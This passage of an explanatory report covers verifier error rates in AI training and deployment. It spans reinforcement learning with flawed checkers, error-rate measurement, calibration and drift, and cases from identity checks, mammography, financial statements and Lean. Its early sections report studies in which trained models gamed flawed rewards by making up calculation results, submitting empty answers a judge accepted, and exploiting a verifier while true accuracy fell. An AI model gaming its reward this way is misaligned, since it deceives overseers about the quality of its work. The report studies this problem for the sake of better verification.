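The systematic false acceptances did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the models learned to give them. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned a reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so learning stopped at a *plateau*. The technical word caused a *collapse*. The models adopted a way of answering associated with the word, rather than simply adding it to their usual working. This way of answering included making up the results of calculations, and training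 rewarded it until the models almost never got a correct answer.

To find out which features cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers with a given feature were better or worse than average before training. This measure, the *conditional advantage*, is the average group-relative score that a perfect checker would have given answers with the feature. They then trained 51 models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase.

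Phrases associated with good answers tended to cause a plateau. Phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, and otherwise tended to disappear. For example, two phrases had similar conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14. With the first, which appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, the model ended up with almost no correct answers. With the second, which appeared in 5.9%, the model reached 89% correct.

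Youden's index (*J*), measured before training, would not predict this. A checker that accepts any answer containing a phrase found in 12.8% of answers starts with a false acceptance rate of roughly 13%, so its *J* is about 0.87. The checker that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers had a *J* of only 0.5, yet OLMo trained with it solved 87.4% of problems.

A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers at the start can even do more harm than one that accepts more. Models trained with a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer ended up worse than those trained with one that accepted them on both sides, apparently because the one-sided rewards pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

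Using a perfect checker on one step in ten turned plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept producing the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct working. Delays, plateaus and collapses also appeared in a larger model with 32 billion parameters. All of these errors were artificial, though, and a deliberately simple rule is probably easier to learn than most flaws in a real verifier.

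### Real tests and real judges

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of false acceptances already present in a widely used set of unit tests. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP programming tasks. One earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance.

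After 400 steps, training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 new tasks, the solve rate of the model trained with them was only 0.20 points lower, and the true gap was probably below 0.75 points. The original tests inflated the training reward but did little or no measurable harm to the model's ability.

False acceptances made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so their share barely grew. Zhang found that the untrained model already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program, which suggests that training had not taught it to exploit the tests. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so training had not converged on a single trick.

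Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set of tests and confirmed genuine errors in 48% of them. Most of the others had failed because of problems with the tests, such as inputs that the task did not allow. The real false acceptance rate was therefore much lower than the rate from the raw comparison.

The reassuring result applies to small models and short training. A longer run of 800 steps also showed no growth in false acceptances, but training improved both versions only slightly, by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks and less than 2 on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would therefore be about a third of the gain. In a later analysis, the model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on new tasks whose original tests were weak. That result depended heavily on five tasks and did not clearly recur in other models.

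Language-model judges have performed worse as training rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. In another experiment, a model learned to exploit a judge trained specifically to check answers, and its true results fell while its reward kept rising.

A likely reason for the difference is that a program that wrongly passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next, whereas an answer style that a judge wrongly accepts may work on every problem. If so, a developer choosing a verifier for training should worry less about its overall false acceptance rate than about whether one easy behaviour can get wrong answers accepted on many tasks.

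### Strict checks for training, selective ones for review

OpenAI lets its training checks be over-sensitive but keeps its deployed code reviewer selective. Trębacz and colleagues write that training checks can use extra information about a task, whereas the reviewer often has to guess what a developer intended. They also warn that a single verifier used for both purposes could fail at both.

The difference in harm between the two errors supports OpenAI's choice. In training, a false alarm only withholds a reward and doesn't waste a developer's time. A missed fault is a bigger problem, because the model may learn to repeat it. If OpenAI used its selective reviewer as the reward, every kind of fault that the reviewer leaves out would become a false acceptance.

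The experiments mostly suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. They did more harm at the same *J* in the test by Rad and colleagues, and only systematic false acceptances caused a collapse in the arithmetic experiments. However, Trębacz and colleagues give no measurements comparing strict and lenient training checks, and Zhang's results suggest that stricter tests don't always produce a better model.

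The strongest reason for caution is that verifiers may reject correct answers most often on hard problems, where correct answers are scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If a model solves a hard problem on 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including a correct one. If the verifier rejects 49% of correct answers, the chance that the group includes a rewarded correct attempt falls to 8%, so the model has about half as many opportunities to learn from success. On a problem the model solves 60% of the time, the same rejection rate would still leave a rewarded correct attempt in about 95% of groups.

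If a verifier rejects every correct answer to a certain kind of problem, the model learns nothing from those problems, no matter how long it trains. Systematic false rejections can also change how a model writes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to pass its checks may become overly cautious or write in a stylised way, which would make its code harder to review.

Making the verifier more lenient on hard problems leads it to reward more wrong answers, because nearly all attempts at those problems are wrong. If 2% of attempts are correct, 73% of the answers that the lenient verifier from the first example rewards would be wrong, compared with 33% for the strict one. The model can still learn from such rewards if the verifier's errors are random, but if the wrong answers it rewards share a feature that the model can reproduce, the model may learn to produce that feature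 instead of correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers recommend putting acceptance precision first, while others recommend maximizing *J*. Maximizing *J* makes sense when errors are close to random, and putting precision first makes sense when a model could learn to trigger false acceptances. Developers seldom know in advance which situation they are in, so OpenAI's preference for strict training checks is a reasonable default, provided that someone measures false rejections separately on the hardest problems.

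A developer can also recover some of those correct answers without relaxing the first check. *TinyV* sends an answer to a small language model only after a rule-based maths checker rejects it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The second check's false acceptance rate is unreported, so it is unclear how much it adds to the errors the trained model can exploit.

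## Measuring error rates and keeping the setting valid

A team that sets a threshold needs to know how often the verifier makes each error at that threshold, on outputs from the generator whose work it will check. The team also needs the base rate of faults and, if it uses the cost formula, evidence that scores near the threshold are calibrated. The false acceptance rate is usually the hardest of these to measure, because it can be estimated only from wrong outputs, and a good generator produces few of them.

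### The rule of three

Suppose a verifier rejects all of the *n* wrong outputs in a test. If its true false acceptance rate is *a* and the outputs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − a)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *a* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − a) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *a*, ln(1 − a) is close to −a, so

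a ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models and credits the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Medical researchers use the rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that a treatment may cause harm even if none was seen in a trial.

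| False acceptance rate to rule out | Wrong outputs needed, with none accepted | Outputs to label if 20% are wrong | Outputs to label if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 295 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 | 149,750 |

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong outputs. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, someone has to label about 150,000 outputs to find them.

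These numbers are minimums. A single false acceptance raises the last requirement from 2,995 wrong outputs to about 4,740. A verifier that meets the limit can also easily fail the test. If its true false-acceptance rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 2,995 wrong outputs.

Small tests give very little evidence about rare errors. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful response. A model that responds harmfully 0.1% of the time is 77% as likely to produce that result as one that does so 0.05% of the time, so the test hardly helps to distinguish them.

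For many users, it is enough to measure the share of *accepted* outputs that are wrong, which takes less work. Showing that this share is below 0.1% takes 2,995 accepted outputs with no errors among them, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, a 0.1% share corresponds to a false acceptance rate of about 5%, so the number of outputs needed is close to that in the first row. However, the result stops being valid if faults become more common.

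### Choosing which outputs to label

The rule of three applies only to independent outputs, and several attempts at one problem are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of eight attempts per problem in which a maths checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula for effective votes, eight attempts with that correlation count as 1.7 independent ones, so 3,000 wrong outputs would count as only about 640. The problem was even worse for Yin and colleagues. Most of the false rejections they counted came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, so further solutions to those tasks would have added almost no information.

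The simplest remedy is to label one output per problem. Similarly, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser scanner, allows a whole recorded sequence to count as one unit.

A team can also look for wrong outputs where they are most likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest samples content with high risk scores more heavily, then weights each item in the estimate by the inverse of its chance of selection. This found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels.

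Relying too heavily on the risk score when sampling makes the estimate less certain, because a few violations that looked safe then receive very large weights. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the most aggressive weighting made the uncertainty 2.9 times as wide as a moderate weighting did. For the same reason, the risk score should not come from the verifier under test. The verifier's false acceptances are wrong outputs that it scored as probably correct, so they would be the least likely to enter the sample.

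### Errors in the reference labels

Measured error rates also depend on how accurate the labels are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and labellers mark 1% of the correct outputs as wrong and 5% of the wrong outputs as correct.

| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 9,702 | 98 |
| Really wrong | 10 | 190 |

About a third of the outputs labelled wrong (98 of 288) are really correct. Suppose the verifier has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. It accepts 2 of the 190 outputs that really are wrong and 93 of the 98 mislabelled ones, so its measured false acceptance rate is 95/288, or 33%, although the true rate is 1%. The measured false rejection rate is 5.1%, close to the true 5%, because only a tiny share of the outputs labelled correct are mislabelled (10 outputs).

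Labels in real datasets can be worse than this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that labelled a set of a model's answers as wrong and later found that 16.4% of them were correct. A perfect verifier tested on those labels would appear to accept 16.4% of wrong answers. In the citation benchmark HALLMARK, an audit found that 27 entries labelled as fabricated were real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them as fabricated and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. If Kim and colleagues had kept the original labels, they would have counted these false alarms as correct and given Sonnet credit for more of them.

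The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person recheck the outputs where the verifier and the label disagree. In the example, checking the 95 accepted outputs labelled as wrong would show that 93 were correct. But rechecking only disagreements overstates the verifier's accuracy, because it misses every mistake that the verifier and the labellers share. The second person should therefore also check a random sample of the outputs where the verifier and the label agree.

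Once a team has estimated both error rates from a labelled sample, it can use the verifier's own verdicts to estimate how many outputs are correct. If the verifier accepts a share *A* of all outputs, then

share correct = (A − a) / (1 − a − r)

where *a* and *r* are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction for benchmark scores, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates to adjust the pass mark of a safety test. If a verifier with rates of 10% and 5% accepts 93.3% of outputs, about 98% are correct and the base rate of faults is 2%. The correction is fragile when faults are rare. If the false rejection rate were really 6%, the same 93.3% would imply a base rate of only 0.8%.

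### Testing and repairing calibration

To test calibration, a developer groups labelled outputs by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its outputs that are correct. A plot of one against the other is called a *reliability diagram*, and a calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal. If they do not, the developer can fit a rising curve that converts each score into the observed share of correct outputs, then test the converted scores on labelled outputs not used in the fit. The conversion changes what a score means but does not make the verifier better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

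A developer can also encourage calibration by training the verifier with a *proper* loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. They also tested the verifier's calibration on the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the one the system would submit. This is good practice because choosing the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by chance, so a verifier can be calibrated on all answers and still be overconfident about the chosen ones.

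A threshold of 0.99 is especially hard to check. Suppose 300 labelled outputs have scores close to 0.99, and 3 of them are wrong. That matches the 1% error rate expected of a calibrated verifier, but the true share of wrong outputs at that score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. At the lower end, accepting them makes sense even if a false acceptance is 400 times as costly as a false rejection, but at the upper end it makes sense only if a false acceptance is less than about 34 times as costly. Narrowing the range to between 0.8% and 1.2% would take roughly 9,500 labelled outputs with scores close to 0.99.

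Fitting a curve to all the scores does not solve this problem. Most of the errors used to fit it have lower scores, so its value near 0.99 depends largely on the shape the developer assumed. Overall measures can also hide the problem. If outputs scored at 99% are correct 97% of the time, they contain three times as many errors as expected, but the miscalibration adds only 0.0004 to their average Brier score.

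Counting errors among all the outputs above the threshold takes fewer labels, but it gives an average error rate, which can be lower than the rate just above the threshold. Suppose 1,000 outputs score above the threshold and 6 are wrong, so 99.4% are correct. If 5 of those errors are among the 100 lowest-scoring outputs, only 95% of that group is correct, and a user for whom accepting a wrong output is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct one should not accept the group.

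### Too few errors to certify a threshold

Better generators make this measurement harder. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested methods that certify a threshold, guaranteeing with 90% confidence that at most a target share of accepted answers is wrong. Seven small models solved school maths problems, and Balaji set each model's thresholds using 67 to 158 labelled problems.

Qwen3-8B got about 9% of problems wrong, so the sample of 74 problems contained about seven errors. To certify an error rate of 9%, which is no better than accepting every answer, the standard method needed at least 58 accepted answers with no errors. This was possible only if all seven errors were among the 16 or so lowest-scoring answers. With scores based on token probabilities, the method issued a certificate in only 2% of random splits of the data.

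Part of the difficulty came from testing up to 20 thresholds on the same sample, because the method then requires stronger evidence for each. A single threshold fixed in advance requires less than half as many error-free answers. Balaji's own method takes its candidate thresholds from other data and tests them in a fixed order. When the target error rate was 25% below each model's ordinary rate, this raised the average share of answers accepted from 5% to 16%.

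Balaji also points out that a method can meet its 90% guarantee even if most of its certificates are wrong, as long as it rarely issues them. In one simulation, the standard method issued a certificate in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Most of the wrong ones missed the target only slightly, but anyone who relies on a certificate should check how often the method would issue one.

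### Why error rates move after deployment

Even an accurate measurement can go out of date when the generator improves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how 15 language models judged one another's solutions without reference answers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger generator. Gupta and Joshi also cite these figures. The verifier's false acceptance rate was therefore 32% for the weaker generator and 83% for the stronger one.

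These were two different generators, not one model at two stages of training, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the pattern appeared with nearly every verifier, in maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. When strong ones made a mistake, it tended to come early, and they then reasoned consistently from it, so the wrong solution looked sound.

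At these rates, Qwen2.5-72B would accept fewer wrong outputs in total from the stronger generator than from the weaker one only if the weaker one were wrong more than 2.6 times as often.

Harder problems mainly raise the false rejection rate. Zhou and colleagues found that this was partly because verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, sometimes after making a mistake. The verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections examined on hard problems.

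A threshold set on one subject can be nearly useless on another. Balaji applied thresholds set on school maths to other benchmarks, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The share of accepted answers that were wrong exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the other 27. In a typical combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers, so the threshold barely reduced errors.

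Error rates also depend on how a system uses the verifier. When Balaji set thresholds on single attempts and then applied them to the highest-scoring of 32 attempts, the error rate among accepted answers rose in three of the four combinations that issued enough certificates to compare. In the worst case, it rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Earlier messages in a conversation can also shift the rates. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, including a previous check and repair in the conversation cut false rejections by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

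The verifier may change without notice, as when Opus 4.7's false rejection rate in the citation study rose from 7.2% to 15.4% between May and September 2026. Using a dated version of a model may not prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly a judge influenced the preferences of AI agents that adapt to it. With the same dated version of GPT-4o and the same procedure, the influence was strong in eight runs in May and absent in eight runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, though this is a single case.

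### Telling a changed verifier from a changed generator

If a verifier starts rejecting more outputs, the generator may have got worse or the verifier may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the current verifier regularly rescore a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. Because the outputs and labels never change, only a change in the verifier can move its scores away from the labels.

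When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

Li also shows that frequent checking can cause false alarms. A common approach compares recent scores with human labels after every new observation and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, and this approach raised one in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method accumulates evidence in a way that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks. A simpler option is to test on a few dates fixed in advance and require stronger evidence on each.

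A fixed test set cannot show that a stronger generator has started to make subtler mistakes, because it contains none of them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, therefore recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. It also recommends measuring the share of decisions that differ between versions. If an update turns 20 acceptances into rejections and 20 rejections into acceptances, the totals stay the same even though 40 decisions have changed and need review.

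### A working procedure

A team can set a threshold and keep it valid with the following steps:

1. Label a random sample from the intended use, with the same generator, prompts, subject matter and conversation length. Take one output per problem, and don't show the verifier's verdicts to the people labelling.
2. Choose the setting on one part of the sample, using the costs of the two errors or a cap on one of them.
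3. Confirm both error rates on another part. If the setting fails and the team picks a new one, it needs fresh outputs to confirm it, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.
4. After deployment, have people check random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs.
5. Run the fixed labelled set again on a schedule and after every known change to the verifier or its prompt.
6. If either error rate moves outside the range the team can tolerate, label a new sample and choose the setting again.

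Pinterest follows a similar routine for the language model that labels its content. The model's labels must match human labels closely enough before the company uses the model's figures. People then check a random sample every day, and the company periodically tests the model on new expert-labelled examples. Systems that update their thresholds online can automate the last step, but they still need random checks.

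### Auditing accepted outputs

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 outputs in a month, accepting 93,300 and rejecting 6,700. Reviewers find 6 wrong outputs in a random sample of 3,000 accepted ones, and 81 in a random sample of 300 rejected ones. Scaled to the full month, these samples imply that the verifier accepted about 187 wrong outputs and rejected about 1,809, so its false acceptance rate is about 187/1,996, or 9%. The same calculation for correct outputs gives a false rejection rate of about 5%.

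The false acceptance rate is the less certain of the two because it is estimated from only 6 errors. It could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%, so reviewers should spend most of their effort on accepted outputs, even though nearly all of them are correct.

People cannot find false acceptances by auditing only the flagged outputs, however many they check. The table shows two verifiers that each flag 6,700 of 100,000 outputs.

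| | Verifier that misses 10% of faults | Verifier that misses 50% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Faulty outputs accepted | 200 | 1,800 |

Reviewers who examine every flag will find 1,800 faults and 4,900 false alarms in both cases. The 1,600 additional faults are all among the accepted outputs. A fall in the number of flags is just as ambiguous, because the generator may be making fewer mistakes or making mistakes that are harder for the verifier to catch.

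User complaints are a poor substitute for checking accepted outputs. Dobi and colleagues note that people underreport many harms and may not report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the measured share of harmful views was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports. A user who receives a subtly wrong proof or diagnosis may be even less likely to complain, because they may never notice the error.

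## High-stakes uses and what happens after a rejection

Under the threshold formula, high stakes justify a strict verifier, one that makes very few false acceptances, only if false acceptances become more harmful while false rejections still do little harm. The harm from a false rejection depends on the *fallback*, meaning what happens to a correct output after the verifier rejects it.

Suppose that using the fallback costs *d*, that it recovers a correct output with probability *g*, and that losing the output for good does harm *H*. Then

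C_FR = d + (1 − g) × H

The table shows the acceptance threshold when *d* is 1 and the two possible harms, C_FA and *H*, are equal.

| Chance that the fallback recovers a correct output | Threshold if both harms are 1,000 | Threshold if both harms are 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

Making both harms ten times as large hardly changes the threshold unless the fallback is nearly perfect. The quality of the fallback matters much more, and four uses of verifiers show how much that quality varies.

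| Use | What acceptance means | What follows a rejection | Error kept low first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The person gets access | Another attempt or another method | Accepting an impostor |
| Breast screening | The woman goes home until the next screening | Further tests | Missing a cancer |
| Financial statements, with fixed rules | The figures count as consistent | An accountant investigates | Flagging a sound statement |
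| Formal proof | The theorem counts as proved | The author repairs the proof | Accepting an invalid proof |

### Limits for identity checks

A face or fingerprint system compares two samples, gives them a similarity score and treats them as coming from the same person if the score passes a threshold. Specialists call a false acceptance a *false match* and a false rejection a *false non-match*. They usually choose a false match rate first and then measure how many genuine users the system rejects at that setting. According to slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy".

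For biometric logins to an existing account, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, but only recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. Its reason is that a genuine user who is rejected can usually try again or log in another way. It also requires every service to offer an option that does not use biometrics.

If a user's attempts were independent, a system with a 5% false non-match rate would reject the same person twice in a row once in 400 times. Retries help impostors too. NIST allows up to 50 consecutive failures before the service must switch off the biometric check, or 100 if the system can detect tricks such as masks. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, an impostor who used every attempt would have about a 0.5% or 1% chance of getting in. These figures are rough because one person's attempts are not independent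 in practice. NIST also requires a physical device, such as the user's phone, alongside the biometric check, so an impostor would need to steal that first.

The rules on false rejections are stricter when someone opens an account. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) keep the limit of 1 in 10,000 for false matches but require a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better. This makes sense because a new applicant has no other login to use. Services must also give applicants a way to resolve failures, and NIST recommends offering *trusted referees*, who are trained to help applicants that the standard process cannot handle.

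A service may also search its database for people applying twice under different names. Here a match counts against the applicant, so a false match harms an honest person. NIST allows at most one false match per 1,000 searches, which could still affect 1,000 of every million applicants. NIST therefore forbids services from refusing anyone because of such a match until a person has reviewed it.

### What the identity tests measured

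NIST regularly tests commercial face-matching algorithms at a false match rate of one in a million, much stricter than its own requirement. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes the March 2026 results, in which an algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photos rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at that false match rate.

Photo quality greatly affects how often face recognition rejects genuine matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best algorithm as of 30 March 2026 missed one in 500 genuine pairs of police mugshots, but about one in 30 when one photo came from a visa and the other from a kiosk camera. A buyer who saw only the mugshot result would greatly underestimate false rejections at a kiosk.

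False match rates vary even more between groups of people. The top algorithm in March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of one face-recognition company reports much smaller racial differences in practice. NIST requires services to use one threshold for everyone, so a system with large differences can meet the limit for every group only if its threshold is strict enough for the group with the most false matches. That threshold will be stricter than necessary for everyone else and will reject more of them.

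The limit also depends on who the impostors are. NIST defines it for impostors who make no special effort to deceive the system. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* describes a US Department of Homeland Security test of 16 systems that match a selfie to an identity document. The median system's false match rate was 11 times as high when impostors were demographically similar to their targets. At that ratio, a system that accepts 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors would accept about 1 in 900 similar ones.

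Three of the 16 systems rejected more than half of genuine users, possibly because of configuration problems. Five met all of the department's stricter goals. Paravision, which developed one of the five, reports a false match rate below 0.01% even for similar impostors and a false non-match rate below 0.08%. A system can therefore keep impostors out without rejecting as many genuine users as the worst systems did.

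Low false match rates are unusually easy to measure, because testers can compare each volunteer's photo with photos of other people. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier test by the department in which 1,633 volunteers provided more than 500,000 comparisons between different people. Testers of proofs or code have no comparable way to produce realistic wrong outputs.

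A fraudster opening an account can pass the face match by putting their own photo on a forged document. The document check and any search of official records must then catch the forgery. NIST lets document checks accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. The Homeland Security tests suggest that even these limits are hard to meet. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one of seven document checkers met the department's target for false acceptances and a different one met its target for false rejections, but none met both.

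If a document check wrongly rejects 10% of genuine applicants and the face match wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, 10.9% of genuine applicants would fail the first attempt and need a retry or a person's help, even though both checks would meet NIST's limits.

### Breast screening

In breast screening, accepting a mammogram means telling the woman that it shows no sign of cancer. A false acceptance is a missed cancer, and a false rejection is the recall of a healthy woman for more tests. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to AI-supported reading. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in a *Lancet* paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

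The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. It never cleared a mammogram by itself, so when it gave a cancer a low score, the woman lost the second reading but a radiologist could still find the cancer.

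The trial mainly compared *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. It aimed to show that AI support did not increase them by more than an agreed margin. The margin limits false acceptances, although it applies to the difference between two methods rather than to an error rate. The first two rows of the table come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), and the other two follow from them.

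| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| All cancers diagnosed per 1,000 women | 7.9 | 6.7 |

AI-supported reading detected a larger share of cancers without causing more false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to earlier results from the trial reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. If only one radiologist had read each mammogram, the cut would have been about half, so most mammograms must have had only one reader.

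The effect on interval cancers is less certain. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the agreed margin, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Most of the extra cancers found at screening would therefore not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period under standard reading. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those women harms them without any benefit.

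A missed cancer can be fatal, but screening programmes cannot recall everyone with a slightly suspicious mammogram. Increasing the false rejection rate by one percentage point would mean recalling about 10 more healthy women per 1,000, which is more than the number of cancers diagnosed. Each recall causes worry, and some lead to a biopsy. The Swedish approach avoids much of this trade-off by giving the riskiest mammograms a second reading before anyone decides whether to recall the woman.

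### Financial statements

A company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement must agree with one another. For example, the cash at the end of the cash flow statement should equal the cash on the balance sheet. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests whether fixed rules and language models can tell consistent statements from inconsistent ones. It uses the filings of 43 large US companies and creates each faulty version by changing one figure by 0.5% to 20%. The main comparison covers 43 clean statements and 62 faulty ones whose changed figure is visible to the verifier.

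| Verifier | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |

The fixed rules check 15 relationships that hold in every clean statement, so they never raise a false alarm. They found every error that broke a link between two statements but few of the others. Panda also tried allowing larger discrepancies before flagging an error. On the full benchmark, raising the tolerance from 0.01% to 5% cut the share of errors found from 52.8% to 21.5%. The looser setting had no advantage because there were no false alarms to remove.

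Adding rules caused the opposite problem. With 30 relationships, the rules found every error but also flagged every clean statement. Some of the extra rules assumed that the visible figures were complete. One, for example, treated equipment purchases as a company's only investment spending.

Many language models made the same mistake of treating a harmless difference as an error. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, inventory and money owed by customers, got $18.2 billion, and objected that total current assets were listed as $35.0 billion. Its sum was right, but the total also includes other assets that the simplified statement left out. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had found a real but harmless difference of this kind. The prompt probably made this worse by listing simplified relationships for the models to check, so a better prompt could greatly reduce their false alarm rates.

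Llama 4 Scout flags 87.1% of faulty statements, but it is only 1.04 times as likely to flag a faulty statement as a clean one. A flag from it is therefore almost no evidence of an error.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to get everything right, but some of its success came from a flaw in the test. Changing a figure by a small percentage could produce a value like $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes cited the odd decimals. When Panda rounded the changed figures, the model found 79.0% of errors, still with no false alarms. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every clean statement, so users cannot assume that an upgrade will preserve a good balance between missed errors and false alarms. All the models tested are older than today's leading ones.

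Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but the test included only 43 clean statements, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 statements, 100 of which contain an error. Sonnet 4 would find about 79 of the errors, but it could also flag up to about 810 clean statements, so its precision could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. The fixed rules would find about 52 of the errors and flag no clean statements.

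As with code review, the fixed rules do almost no harm if accountants still audit the statements that pass. If the company stops auditing those statements, nearly half of the errors get through, so a verifier that raises no false alarms can still miss far too many errors for high-stakes work.

### Proofs checked by Lean

Lean comes closer than any of these to making no false acceptances. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the definitions, the permitted assumptions and earlier results. A persuasive but invalid argument fails because at least one of its steps does not follow. A wrong proof of the formal statement can pass only if the checking software has a fault or someone finds a way around the software.

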